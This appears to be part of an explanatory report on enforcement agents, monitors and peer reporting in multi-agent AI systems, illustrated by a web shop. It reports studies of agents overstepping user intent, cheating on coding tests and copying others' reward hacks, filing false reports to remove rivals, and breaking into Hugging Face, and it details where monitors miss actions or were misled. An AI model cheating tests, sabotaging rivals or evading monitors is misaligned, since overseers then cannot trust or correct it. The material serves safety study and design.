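OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve that monitoring, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different kind of failure.

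## Enforcement agents: what they see, decide and may do

After the July attack, OpenAI extended its use of models that monitor other models. Such a model is an enforcement agent, whose task is to watch other agents and to block, correct, remove or report them. The web shop needs one for decisions that fixed checks can't make. Its refund software can enforce a £200 limit, but it can't determine whether a photograph shows a cracked lamp, or whether "tidy up the old product pages" gives a coding agent permission to delete 300 of them. The shop has to decide what information the enforcement agent gets, how it judges that information and what it may do in response.

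### What the enforcement agent observes

Suppose a coding agent proposes the command that deletes the 300 pages. The enforcement agent could receive only the command, or it could also receive the employee's request, the files the coding agent has read, and the coding agent's explanation and reasoning, though more information can make the verdict worse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to approve an action. It removes the results of tool calls because they may contain hostile instructions from outside sources. When Anthropic restored both, the checker did worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked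 things users had plainly asked for. Because the chosen design leaves out tool results, if an agent cancels order 4471 and the user never mentioned a number, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

Reviewing code requires more context. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer did significantly better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. A reviewer can catch the shop's mix-up of dollars and cents, for instance, only by reading both agents' changes.

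Enforcement agents can also watch the traffic between agents. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that follows data from agent to agent. In its developers' test of 5,000 synthetic flows in an online shop run by five agents, the system prevented 98.3% of violations, compared with 78.8% for checks at each agent's boundary.

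Delegation can make an unauthorised action look authorised. For example, an employee might ask an orchestrator to check the product pages for errors, and the orchestrator might tell a sub-agent to delete the faulty pages. The sub-agent receives that order as a user's message, so the deletion seems to have the employee's approval. Anthropic therefore runs its checker when the orchestrator delegates, while the employee's original request is still visible and the checker can block the order. The checker runs again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it, but can then only attach a warning.

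### How it reaches a verdict

Some enforcement systems match actions against fixed patterns. *Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) uses this method because the same action always gets the same verdict and people can see which rule produced it. The method suits a rule such as "no single investment may exceed 5% of the portfolio". But the paper's rules for essay-writing agents forbid invented facts, and pattern matching can't establish whether a claim is true.

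Anthropic's Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can easily review and undo. A model judges all other actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model considers the case again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

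The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system 17%.

### Scoring an agent's past conduct

An enforcement agent can also take an agent's record into account. Gaurav and colleagues divide rules into coercive ones, which always block the action, normative ones, which produce a warning, and mimetic ones, which describe good practice. Interventions can be coercive (blocking the action), normative (issuing a warning) or adaptive (depending on the agent's history). Under adaptive intervention, a trusted agent gets a warning for its first violation, but a repeat violation or a low trust score leads to escalation. If the score falls far enough, the system can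 block everything the agent does or call a human.

The paper gives two different formulas for the score. In the main text it is

trust = α(1 − Vₙ/N) + β(1 − V꜀/N) + γ(1 − Vₘ/N) − δS

N is the number of actions the agent has taken, and Vₙ, V꜀ and Vₘ count its normative, coercive and mimetic violations. S adds up the severity of its violations, with recent ones counting more. The Greek letters are weights that the owner sets. The appendix has

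trust = 1 − (αV꜀ + βVₙ + γVₘ + δS) / (N + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

If every weight is 1 and a refund agent commits its only violation on its thousandth action, a coercive one with the maximum severity of 1, its score falls from 3 to about 2 under the first formula and from 1 to 0.998 under the second. Gaurav and colleagues include severity so that one grave violation counts even in a long clean record, but the second formula divides severity by the length of that record.

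Even under the first formula, the penalty can fade quickly. If each new action reduces the weight of past violations by 10%, a violation adds only about 0.005 to S after 50 more actions. An agent might take that many actions in a few minutes.

Gaurav and colleagues tested the system on agents that wrote essays and agents that traded shares, using three open models. In ordinary trading runs, it blocked 33 of 42 trades, all because they exceeded the 5% limit. When the researchers added agents that deliberately broke rules, it blocked 693. Each model had more than 380 violations in these runs, yet the average trust score fell only from 0.673 to 0.639, so an owner who relied on the score would barely have noticed. The system blocked trades using fixed rules that did not need the trust score.

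The essay agents' average scores ranged from 1.3 to 2.3, above the maximum of 1 given in the appendix, so they aren't comparable with the trading scores. Only one essay (6.7%) passed the audit in the governed runs. The main results leave out how many harmless trades the system blocked and how many planted violations it missed.

### From a log entry to a shutdown

The table lists an enforcement agent's possible powers, roughly from mildest to strongest. In the example, one of the shop's agents tries to export the customer list.

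| Power | What happens | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Software records the attempt | Somebody may have to read the entry |
| Warn | The agent gets a note that the list is outside its task | It may drop a step it needed |
| Block | The export doesn't run | The agent has to find another way |
| Correct | The export runs without names and addresses | The agent may act as if it had the full list |
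| Quarantine | The agent loses its passwords and its access to shared files | Others wait for its part of the work |
| Shut down | The agent stops for good | Unfinished work is lost or left half done |
| Call a human | A manager decides what happens next | The manager's time, and a delay |

An enforcement agent can call a human while using any of its other powers. In an example of serious tool misuse from *AAGATE* (2025), a design for a governance platform, the platform isolates the container in which the agent runs, revokes the agent's access tokens and opens a top-priority incident. For a less urgent weakness in a software supplier's product, the platform tracks the problem, applies a fix and notifies the owner.

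The stronger powers are also risky. An enforcement agent that can revoke any password can halt the whole shop by mistake, and shutting down an orchestrator leaves its sub-agents with no agent to report to. To limit the damage, the shop could let the enforcement agent quarantine one agent on its own but require a manager's approval to quarantine five.

### When an alarm stops nothing

An enforcement agent that can only write to a log can't stop a harmful action in progress. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) examined five common designs and frameworks in which an agent can have its plan reviewed before acting. By default, all five treated the review as advice and carried out plans even after recording that they were unsafe. The developers had added reviews to improve the quality of the work, so they hadn't provided a way for a review to block a plan.

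Wang uses "enforcement" narrowly, to mean that an unsafe verdict halts the run. If the review flags a harmful plan with probability p_d, and the software halts on a flag with probability p_e, then

probability of stopping a harmful plan = p_d × p_e

Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71, so the reviewer stops about 71% of harmful plans if p_e is 1. If p_e is zero, it stops none, and raising p_d to 0.99 makes no difference.

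To test this, Wang planted harmful steps in agents' plans and ran them with the halt off and on, leaving the reviewer unchanged. In about 200 runs per condition, the harmful step succeeded 48.3% of the time with the halt off and 10.8% with it on. In separate runs on five commercial models, it succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time with the halt on.

The experiment supports the halt better than it supports the theory around it. According to Wang's formula, nearly every planted step should have succeeded with the halt off, and at least 29% with it on. Both actual rates were well below those minimums. Wang attributes the shortfall with the halt off to agents that stopped or abandoned the task on their own.

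Some failures remained because the software couldn't find a verdict in a vague review. xAI's Grok-4 often wrote such reviews, and with the halt on it still carried out 47.3% of the harmful steps on AgentDojo, an independent set of test tasks. Wang trained a small model to interpret unclear reviews. It let through 0.71% of harmful plans, compared with 15.0% for fixed parsing rules, but for one type of unclear review it also halted every harmless task.

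The halt wrongly stopped four of 250 harmless runs (1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.6%). In all four, the reviewer mistook cautious language in the plan, such as a step to verify a user's permission, for a sign of danger. Halting a run with one harmful step also leaves the user's legitimate task unfinished, which the attack figures don't measure.

The "collapse" in Wang's title refers to a separate simulation that Wang cites as motivation. In it, groups of agents ended in crime, starvation or forced conformity. Wang's own experiments used plans with planted faults, so they don't show that ignored alarms caused those groups to fail.

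### Correcting an agent

*Enforcement Agents* (Tamang and Bora, 2025) tested an enforcer that corrected a faulty agent and left it in the group. The simulation had six drones guarding a small central zone. One drone, chosen at random, ignored enemies. A new enemy appeared every 15 steps, and the group succeeded if it kept the zone safe for 1,200 steps. Enforcement agents watched the drones near them. If a drone had an enemy close by and did nothing, the enforcer reset it to normal behaviour.

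The paper covers 30 runs with no enforcer, 30 with one and 30 with two. Its summary and run-by-run log are inconsistent about the runs with one enforcer.

| Enforcers | Success rate in the summary | Successes in the log | Runs with a reset in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| One | 7.4% | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 4 |
| Two | 26.7% | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 19 |

The average run length and the number of resets for one enforcer don't match the log either. By the log's figures, a single enforcer made no detectable difference, since one success in 30 could easily be luck. Two enforcers probably helped, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as eight to none less than 1% of the time.

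The group often failed even after the enforcers had reset the faulty drone. With two enforcers, it failed in 11 of the 19 runs with a reset. Tamang and Bora suggest that enforcers sometimes acted too late because they could cover only a limited area and had trouble telling a passive drone from a malicious one. Every run included a malicious drone, so it isn't known how often six healthy drones would have succeeded.

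Language-model agents have no ready equivalent of the reset. The drone's fault was a setting in a simulation, which the enforcer could change. The shop can clear an agent's context, rewrite its instructions or restart it from an earlier point, but the same model reading the same files may well make the same choice again. Restarting one of the agents in the July attack would have removed its memory of the message board but left in place the material that had led to its false belief about the scorer.

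### What deployed checkers catch and miss

Anthropic's and OpenAI's checkers block individual actions rather than trying to reform the agent. They explain each refusal and let the agent look for a safer way. If Anthropic's checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Anthropic's checker missed 17% of overstepping actions, or about nine of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The checker also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's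 instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

Anthropic has since made the checker the default on most of its plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which the checker caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

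OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, runs its agents in a sandbox and checks only requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the separate agent that decides these requests in place of a human. They report that the sandbox's limits on files and network access stay the same.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way. The other three went to the user, who would have had to review all 720 requests under manual approval.

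The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that overstepped the user's wishes and 99.3% of those prompted by hostile instructions in what the agent read. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This last figure measures only agreement with users, who may approve requests without reading them.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it offers no protection against a model that is strategically hiding its aims. The reviewer also never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox. An agent in the shop could ruin the price calculations there without ever asking to leave.

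OpenAI also has a monitor that reads completed sessions. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, which is reassuring but a weak test, since employees report only what they notice. It also couldn't prevent harm done before it read the session.

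### Nine true alarms among 1,600 false ones

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a swarm takes 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. The checker catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless ones. On average, it would flag nine harmful actions and about 1,600 harmless ones each day.

- true alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
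- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.016 ≈ 1,600

So only nine of about 1,609 alarms, or one in 179, are real, and the tenth harmful action raises no alarm. Reviewing the day's alarms at two minutes each would take a person almost 54 hours.

Wang's test measured the 1.6% false positive rate over whole runs. If each run in the swarm had 100 actions and the checker reviewed each run once, it would judge about 1,000 runs a day and raise only about 16 false alarms. To estimate the number of false alarms, the owner needs to know whether the rate applies to runs or to single actions.

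The shop can raise the share of flagged actions that are harmful by lowering the false positive rate or by checking fewer harmless actions. The next table adds Anthropic's published false positive rate of 0.4% and the 7.2% of actions that left the sandbox in OpenAI's sample. It keeps the 90% catch rate and assumes that all ten harmful actions are among those checked.

| Actions checked | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
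|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 1,600 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 400 | 2.2% |
| 7,200 | 1.6% | 115 | 7% |
| 7,200 | 0.4% | 29 | 24% |

The sandbox helps more than the better checker, provided it contains any harm done inside it. If the shop checked everything, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be true.

The number of false alarms the shop can tolerate depends on what each one triggers. If the checker refuses an action and gives a reason, 1,600 false alarms mean 1,600 retries, most of which take seconds. If it shuts down the agent, the shop loses 1,600 pieces of unfinished work. If it calls a human, that person will soon stop reading the alerts. An enforcement agent can therefore use its milder powers on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence before it quarantines an agent or pages a manager.

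OpenAI made a similar choice when it trained its code reviewer. It accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

### Whether checkers share the faults they look for

Enforcement agents are usually language models too, and they may make the same mistakes as the agents they check. Trębacz says OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are part of the same Codex model. If that model wrongly treats a function as rounding prices up, it may write code with that error and then approve it.

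The evidence that using a different model helps is weak. Different models often make the same errors too, and when Wang tested four defences with the halt turned on, checking by another company's model performed worst. Harmful steps succeeded in 10.3% of its runs, compared with 1.1% for the best defence, which also checked each plan against a clean version. Wang attributes the poor result to blind spots that the companies' models share because their safety training is similar.

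The breakdown by model doesn't fit that explanation well. Under cross-company checking, the only successful attacks were on GPT-5.5, where a third succeeded. When GPT-5.5 checked its own plans, none did. If shared blind spots were the cause, a model should do worst at checking itself. The other company's model may have been a poor reviewer of GPT-5.5's plans. Chance could also have played a part, since the 338 runs were spread over four defences and three models.

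A reviewer's quality probably matters more than who made it. In a separate test of ten open models, Wang found that the best missed 16% of harmful steps in the hardest condition and the worst missed 99%. The worst was the largest model and the strongest planner, so an owner can't assume a capable agent will make a good enforcement agent.

Giving the reviewer a narrower task is a more convincing remedy. An agent trained to finish its work may treat a refused permission as an obstacle, whereas Trębacz and colleagues ask their reviewer only whether one action should go ahead. Wang's results offer some support, since models asked to review their own plans often flagged steps they would otherwise have carried out. But Wang had planted those steps, and a model may find it harder to recognise a mistake in its own reasoning. A narrow task helps most when the agent went wrong because it put too much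 weight on finishing, but it doesn't correct a false belief that the agent and the reviewer share.

The reviewer also has no stake in whether the work gets done, at least at first. That changes if the owner trains or selects reviewers for causing few interruptions, because a reviewer can do well on that measure by approving everything. Giving reviewers a separate job is also not enough to keep them independent, since even the agents that helped investigate the July attack often adopted the viewpoint of those they were studying.

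Human audits can reveal faults that every model shares, but checking random samples isn't enough when harm is rare. In the example with 100,000 actions, the checker lets through about 98,400, one of which is harmful. A person who audits 500 of them a day has about a 0.5% chance of finding it, so they would need about 200 days on average to find one miss.

The shop would learn much more by planting harmful actions in a copy of the system where they can do no damage. If it plants 200 and the checker catches 180, the catch rate is 90%, give or take about four percentage points. This estimate applies only to the kinds of harm the testers thought to plant, so they should also study real incidents, including those that the checker missed and another agent or an employee reported.

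## Agents that report one another: reputation and penalties

A dedicated enforcement agent has to read everything it judges, but the web shop's other agents already read much of that material when they build on one another's code and answer one another's messages. If one of them finds that another has invented a supplier's quote, it can report this with little extra work. Peer reporting also suits places where no single owner controls every agent, such as a marketplace where hundreds of companies' agents compete. The marketplace can't inspect those agents from the inside, but the agents can see how their rivals behave.

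The weakness is that they are rivals. A report that gets a competitor removed helps the reporter whether or not it is true.

### Three markets with dishonest competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested peer reporting in three simulated markets, each with its own norms. In the first, agents write posts advertising a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims. In the second, two chatbots answer the same request, five simulated users choose between them, and the chatbot preferred by more users wins a point. Its norms come from OpenAI's usage policies.

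In the third market, agents fish in a shared lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 a round. A half-full lake regrows by 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can each take 11 indefinitely. If they all take 100, the lake is empty after two rounds and nobody earns anything more. The norms come from a United Nations code for fisheries and require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

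Half the agents in each market were good and half were bad, and all ran on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning them (training them further) on examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved markets or reporting. They gave others hostile instructions, in three strengths. The mildest was to win at all costs, with no mention of reporting. The next hinted that the agent could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and the strongest explicitly instructed it to do so.

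Any agent could report another and give a reason. Under the simplest mechanism, one report was enough to remove an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot markets they also filed many more false reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent messages asking other agents to report a third agent, though nobody had trained them to do this or to file false reports.

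In the fishing market, the same fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest explains both results. In the first two markets, an agent wins votes by removing any rival, but in the fishing market it benefits from removing one that overfishes. Agents with hostile instructions didn't make this distinction. Even those told only to win filed so many false reports in the fishing market that most agents were gone within three rounds.

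More fine-tuning on bad examples led to more false reports, while the number of competitors made no clear difference. The main findings also held for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, which they call Naive, is the one that removes every agent somebody reports.

Checked adds a small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason, and removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation. But the reporter faces no penalty for a failed report, so a bad agent can file another in the next round, and the platform has to pay for another check.

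Backfire uses the same check and removes the reporter if the report fails it. This discourages false reports, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake or is right when the checker is wrong.

RepVote gives every agent a reputation between 0 and 1, based on how its earlier reports turned out. When agents report another agent, the software adds their reputations to that agent's suspicion score. It runs a check only when the score reaches 2/3, which is the reputation of a new agent. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a record of false reports needs others to report the same agent. After the check, the reputation of each agent that reported rises or falls, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

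EscRepVote works the same way, except that each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

### Calculating a reputation

If the check has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its reputation under RepVote is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The formula treats every agent as if it had begun with two valid reports and one false one. A new agent therefore has a reputation of 2/3, and one false report lowers it to 1/2 instead of zero.

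An agent can exploit this by filing enough valid reports to stay influential and mixing in false ones against its rivals. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. Multiplying every false report by a penalty factor k makes it harder. EscRepVote goes further and makes the penalty grow with each false report:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + ... + f))

With k = 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the tenth as 30. An agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports would have these reputations:

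- RepVote: 12 / 23 ≈ 0.52
- a fixed triple penalty: 12 / (13 + 30) ≈ 0.28
- EscRepVote: 12 / (13 + 165) ≈ 0.07

It takes two such agents to trigger a check under RepVote, three under the fixed penalty and ten under EscRepVote.

If the agent keeps filing one false report for every valid one, its reputation settles at 0.5 under RepVote and 0.25 under the fixed penalty. Under EscRepVote it keeps falling towards zero, because credit grows in proportion to the number of valid reports, while the penalty grows with the square of the number of false ones. The table shows what an agent must do to keep its reputation at a newcomer's level.

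| Rule | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones | Most false reports it can file out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 20 | 100 |
| Fixed triple penalty | 60 | 42 |
| EscRepVote | 330 | 9 |

Escalation also punishes honest agents that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the check upholds 95% of an agent's reports. After 200 reports, its reputation is 0.95 under RepVote but only 0.54 under EscRepVote, where it falls to 0.20 after 1,000 reports. The simulations lasted at most 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much, but a swarm that runs for months would gradually come to ignore reports from its most active honest reporters. Letting old mistakes expire would fix that but would allow some laundering again.

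A reputation also lasts only as long as the identity it is attached to. Under any of these rules, a discredited agent would gain by starting again as a newcomer. If an orchestrator can start sub-agents freely, the score has to be attached to the owner rather than to each instance.

### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing agents that had broken no norm. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 means roughly that violators were twice as likely to be removed. The table gives the scores for all 12 combinations of market and bad agent, with the best score in each row in bold.

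| Market | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Advertising | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Advertising | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
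| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
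| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings but was best in only four. Backfire was best in five, all with instructions that hinted at or demanded abusing reports. Backfire removes agents that file false reports, so it quickly gets rid of bad agents that file them constantly. But against the fine-tuned chatbots, it scored 0.72, worse than chance and the lowest score in the table. It removes good agents whenever they or the checker make a mistake.

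If an agent makes a false report, EscRepVote ignores its later reports but removes it only if other agents report it for something the check confirms. This removes bad agents more slowly, but it spares honest agents that make mistakes. An owner who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would do better with EscRepVote, and one who expects open abuse would do better with Backfire. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings.

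Small gaps in the table mean little. In the main results, which average eight runs per setting, EscRepVote with the usual penalty factor of k = 3 scored 2.76 against the fine-tuned advertisers. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different values of k with four runs each, the same setup scored 3.40. That difference is bigger than EscRepVote's lead over RepVote in the same setting. The test still supports a penalty factor above 1, since k = 1 was never the best choice.

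Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that the markets are simplified and that real agents are not simply good or bad. An adversary could also try to mislead the checker, which their experiments did not test. Their formulas assume a single agent that files a constant share of false reports, so they don't cover an agent that adjusts its reporting as its score changes, or a group that works together. Like agents that trade approvals, a group could take turns reporting the same rival. This could force a check, but the rival would be removed only if the check found a violation.

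The experiments also included only one penalty. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that limiting how often an agent can act, or suspending it temporarily, would do less damage when the verdict is wrong but would also deter less.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026), a design for catching robots that collude, makes reporters pay a deposit instead. Reporters get the deposit back with a reward if their evidence holds up, and lose it if the report fails. With a £10 reward and a £30 deposit, reporting pays on average only if the agent is more than 75% sure its report will succeed. The scheme also lets agents report anonymously, which a reputation system can't easily do because it has to record who filed each report. But a deposit won't deter an agent that would gain far more than the deposit from a rival's removal.

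Reputation can also work without removing any agents. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents judged one another from direct dealings and gossip, then chose partners with good reputations, and cooperation continued. However, agents can falsify gossip as easily as they can falsify reports.

### Whether agents report at all

These mechanisms work only if an agent files a report, and in the July attack on Hugging Face no agent is known to have alerted a human. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) measured how often agents report a teammate. They set up 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers had written. Every agent got a short coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so code that followed the instructions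 could not pass them all. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent said it had written the expected answer directly into its code.

The two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the planted confession in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user. The other five models did so in 0% to 20%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message containing it, but the other four usually read it. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat made no reliable difference (31.0% reported it with the warning and 29.0% without). Peer reporting therefore depends heavily on which model the swarm runs on, and an owner can test for it beforehand by planting a confession.

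It is harder to motivate an agent to punish a colleague than to report one, because the punisher usually has to give something up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma in a game where agents can pay to penalise others. Everyone gains if somebody penalises the agents that don't contribute, so each agent would rather leave it to someone else.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) looked at whether agents would write punishment into their own rules. In one game, six agents each received ten tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by half before everyone got an equal share. They could also spend a token to take three from another player. In some runs, the agents proposed and voted on rules. In others, the researchers imposed rules that a search program had found by trial and error.

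Under the program's rules, agents had to contribute everything and punish those that didn't. Across 30 runs in three games, the agents never proposed that one agent should pay to punish another, though they did propose softer penalties, such as a 5% charge for low contributions. The program's rules scored 0.47 for productivity, survival and fair play, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules.

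The result reversed when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter: the imposed rules scored 0.48, and the agents' own rules scored 0.54. Contributing now destroyed value, but the imposed rules still required it and punished agents that refused. Punishment can therefore keep agents following a rule that no longer makes sense.

### How shortcuts spread between agents

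Other agents may copy an offence before a report of it leads to a penalty. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with coding problems that each included a faulty test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

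Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead others to cheat too. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting records with a chosen number of accepted cheats. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. Among GPT-4.1 agents it rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents showed a smaller increase, from 17% to 58%. Luna's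 starting rate was high mainly because the team instructions said code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and many agents seem to have read this as permission to cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw a cheat accepted. But other Claude models can copy cheating from examples. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave the small models' code to other models as examples. With ten examples, up to 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions cheated in the same way, compared with 17% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and under 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

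Hu and colleagues also found that orchestrators that don't cheat themselves can still come to favour agents that do. A reputation score based on passed tests would have the same fault, because it would give the most influence to agents that had learned to fool the tests. When a second agent reviewed the solutions, fewer cheats got through, but it also rejected some genuine solutions.

An agent's messages influence its colleagues less than its accepted code does. In the teams that Ozer and colleagues studied, 62.9% of agents cheated when the fourth agent stayed silent, and 66.2% did when it confessed to cheating. A message saying that it had left the test failing, and why, lowered the share to 55.7%. Rates differed widely between models, as some always cheated and the Claude models never did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 78% when the fourth agent stayed silent, 98% after the confession and 45%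 after the message about the failing test.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) appears to contradict these results. Zhang told agents that a colleague had edited a protected test and had either gone unpunished or had the edit blocked as a violation. In 104 runs across three recent models, no agent edited the test. But Zhang counted only edits to the test, not code written to produce the answer the test expected. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never edited the test here, had cheated in every one of Ozer and colleagues' runs. The study also does not show whether punishing one agent deters others, because agents did not edit the test even when they were told nothing about a colleague.

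### Warnings that come too late

Rejecting a cheat doesn't stop other agents from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. The record still showed them a method that worked on the test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheater.

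Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early, before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated without that label and 82% with it. Without the label, a second warning nearly eliminated cheating. Such warnings also slowed the spread of cheating in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after a planted cheat began to spread, 30% of agents cheated if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings.

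The cheating habit didn't last long without the record. When the networks moved on to a new problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more on the next problem if they stayed in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that hadn't seen one), but the rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. Restarting an agent therefore seems to remove most of the effect, as long as the owner also cleans up the record it will read.

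All these problems involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), Paglieri and co-authors observed something similar in research swarms. According to Zhang's summary, exploits spread through the swarm's shared infrastructure while other agents independently began to report them and enforce norms. Vaid adds that the agents told the group about a cheat but had no tools to stop it.

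The shop could give its agents such a tool by letting any of them hold another agent's change until hidden tests have run. The warning would then come before the system accepts the work. An agent could also use a hold to stall a rival, so each unjustified hold should count against the reputation of the agent that placed it.

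## Tracing each action to an owner: identity, delegated authority and records

Charging an unjustified hold to the agent that placed it works only if the shop's software can identify that agent. Even then, the agent can't compensate a customer, and it may have stopped running before anyone asks. Somebody at the shop has to answer for what the agent did, and finding that person requires a record linking the action to whoever authorised it.

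### One payment, traced back

Suppose the marketing manager wants new photographs for 20 lamp pages and gives an orchestrator £500 to spend. The orchestrator starts a sub-agent for each page, and each sub-agent may pay a photo-editing service. A week later, the bookkeeper finds a £20 payment that nobody recognises. To trace it, the bookkeeper needs the records in the table, starting from the bottom row.

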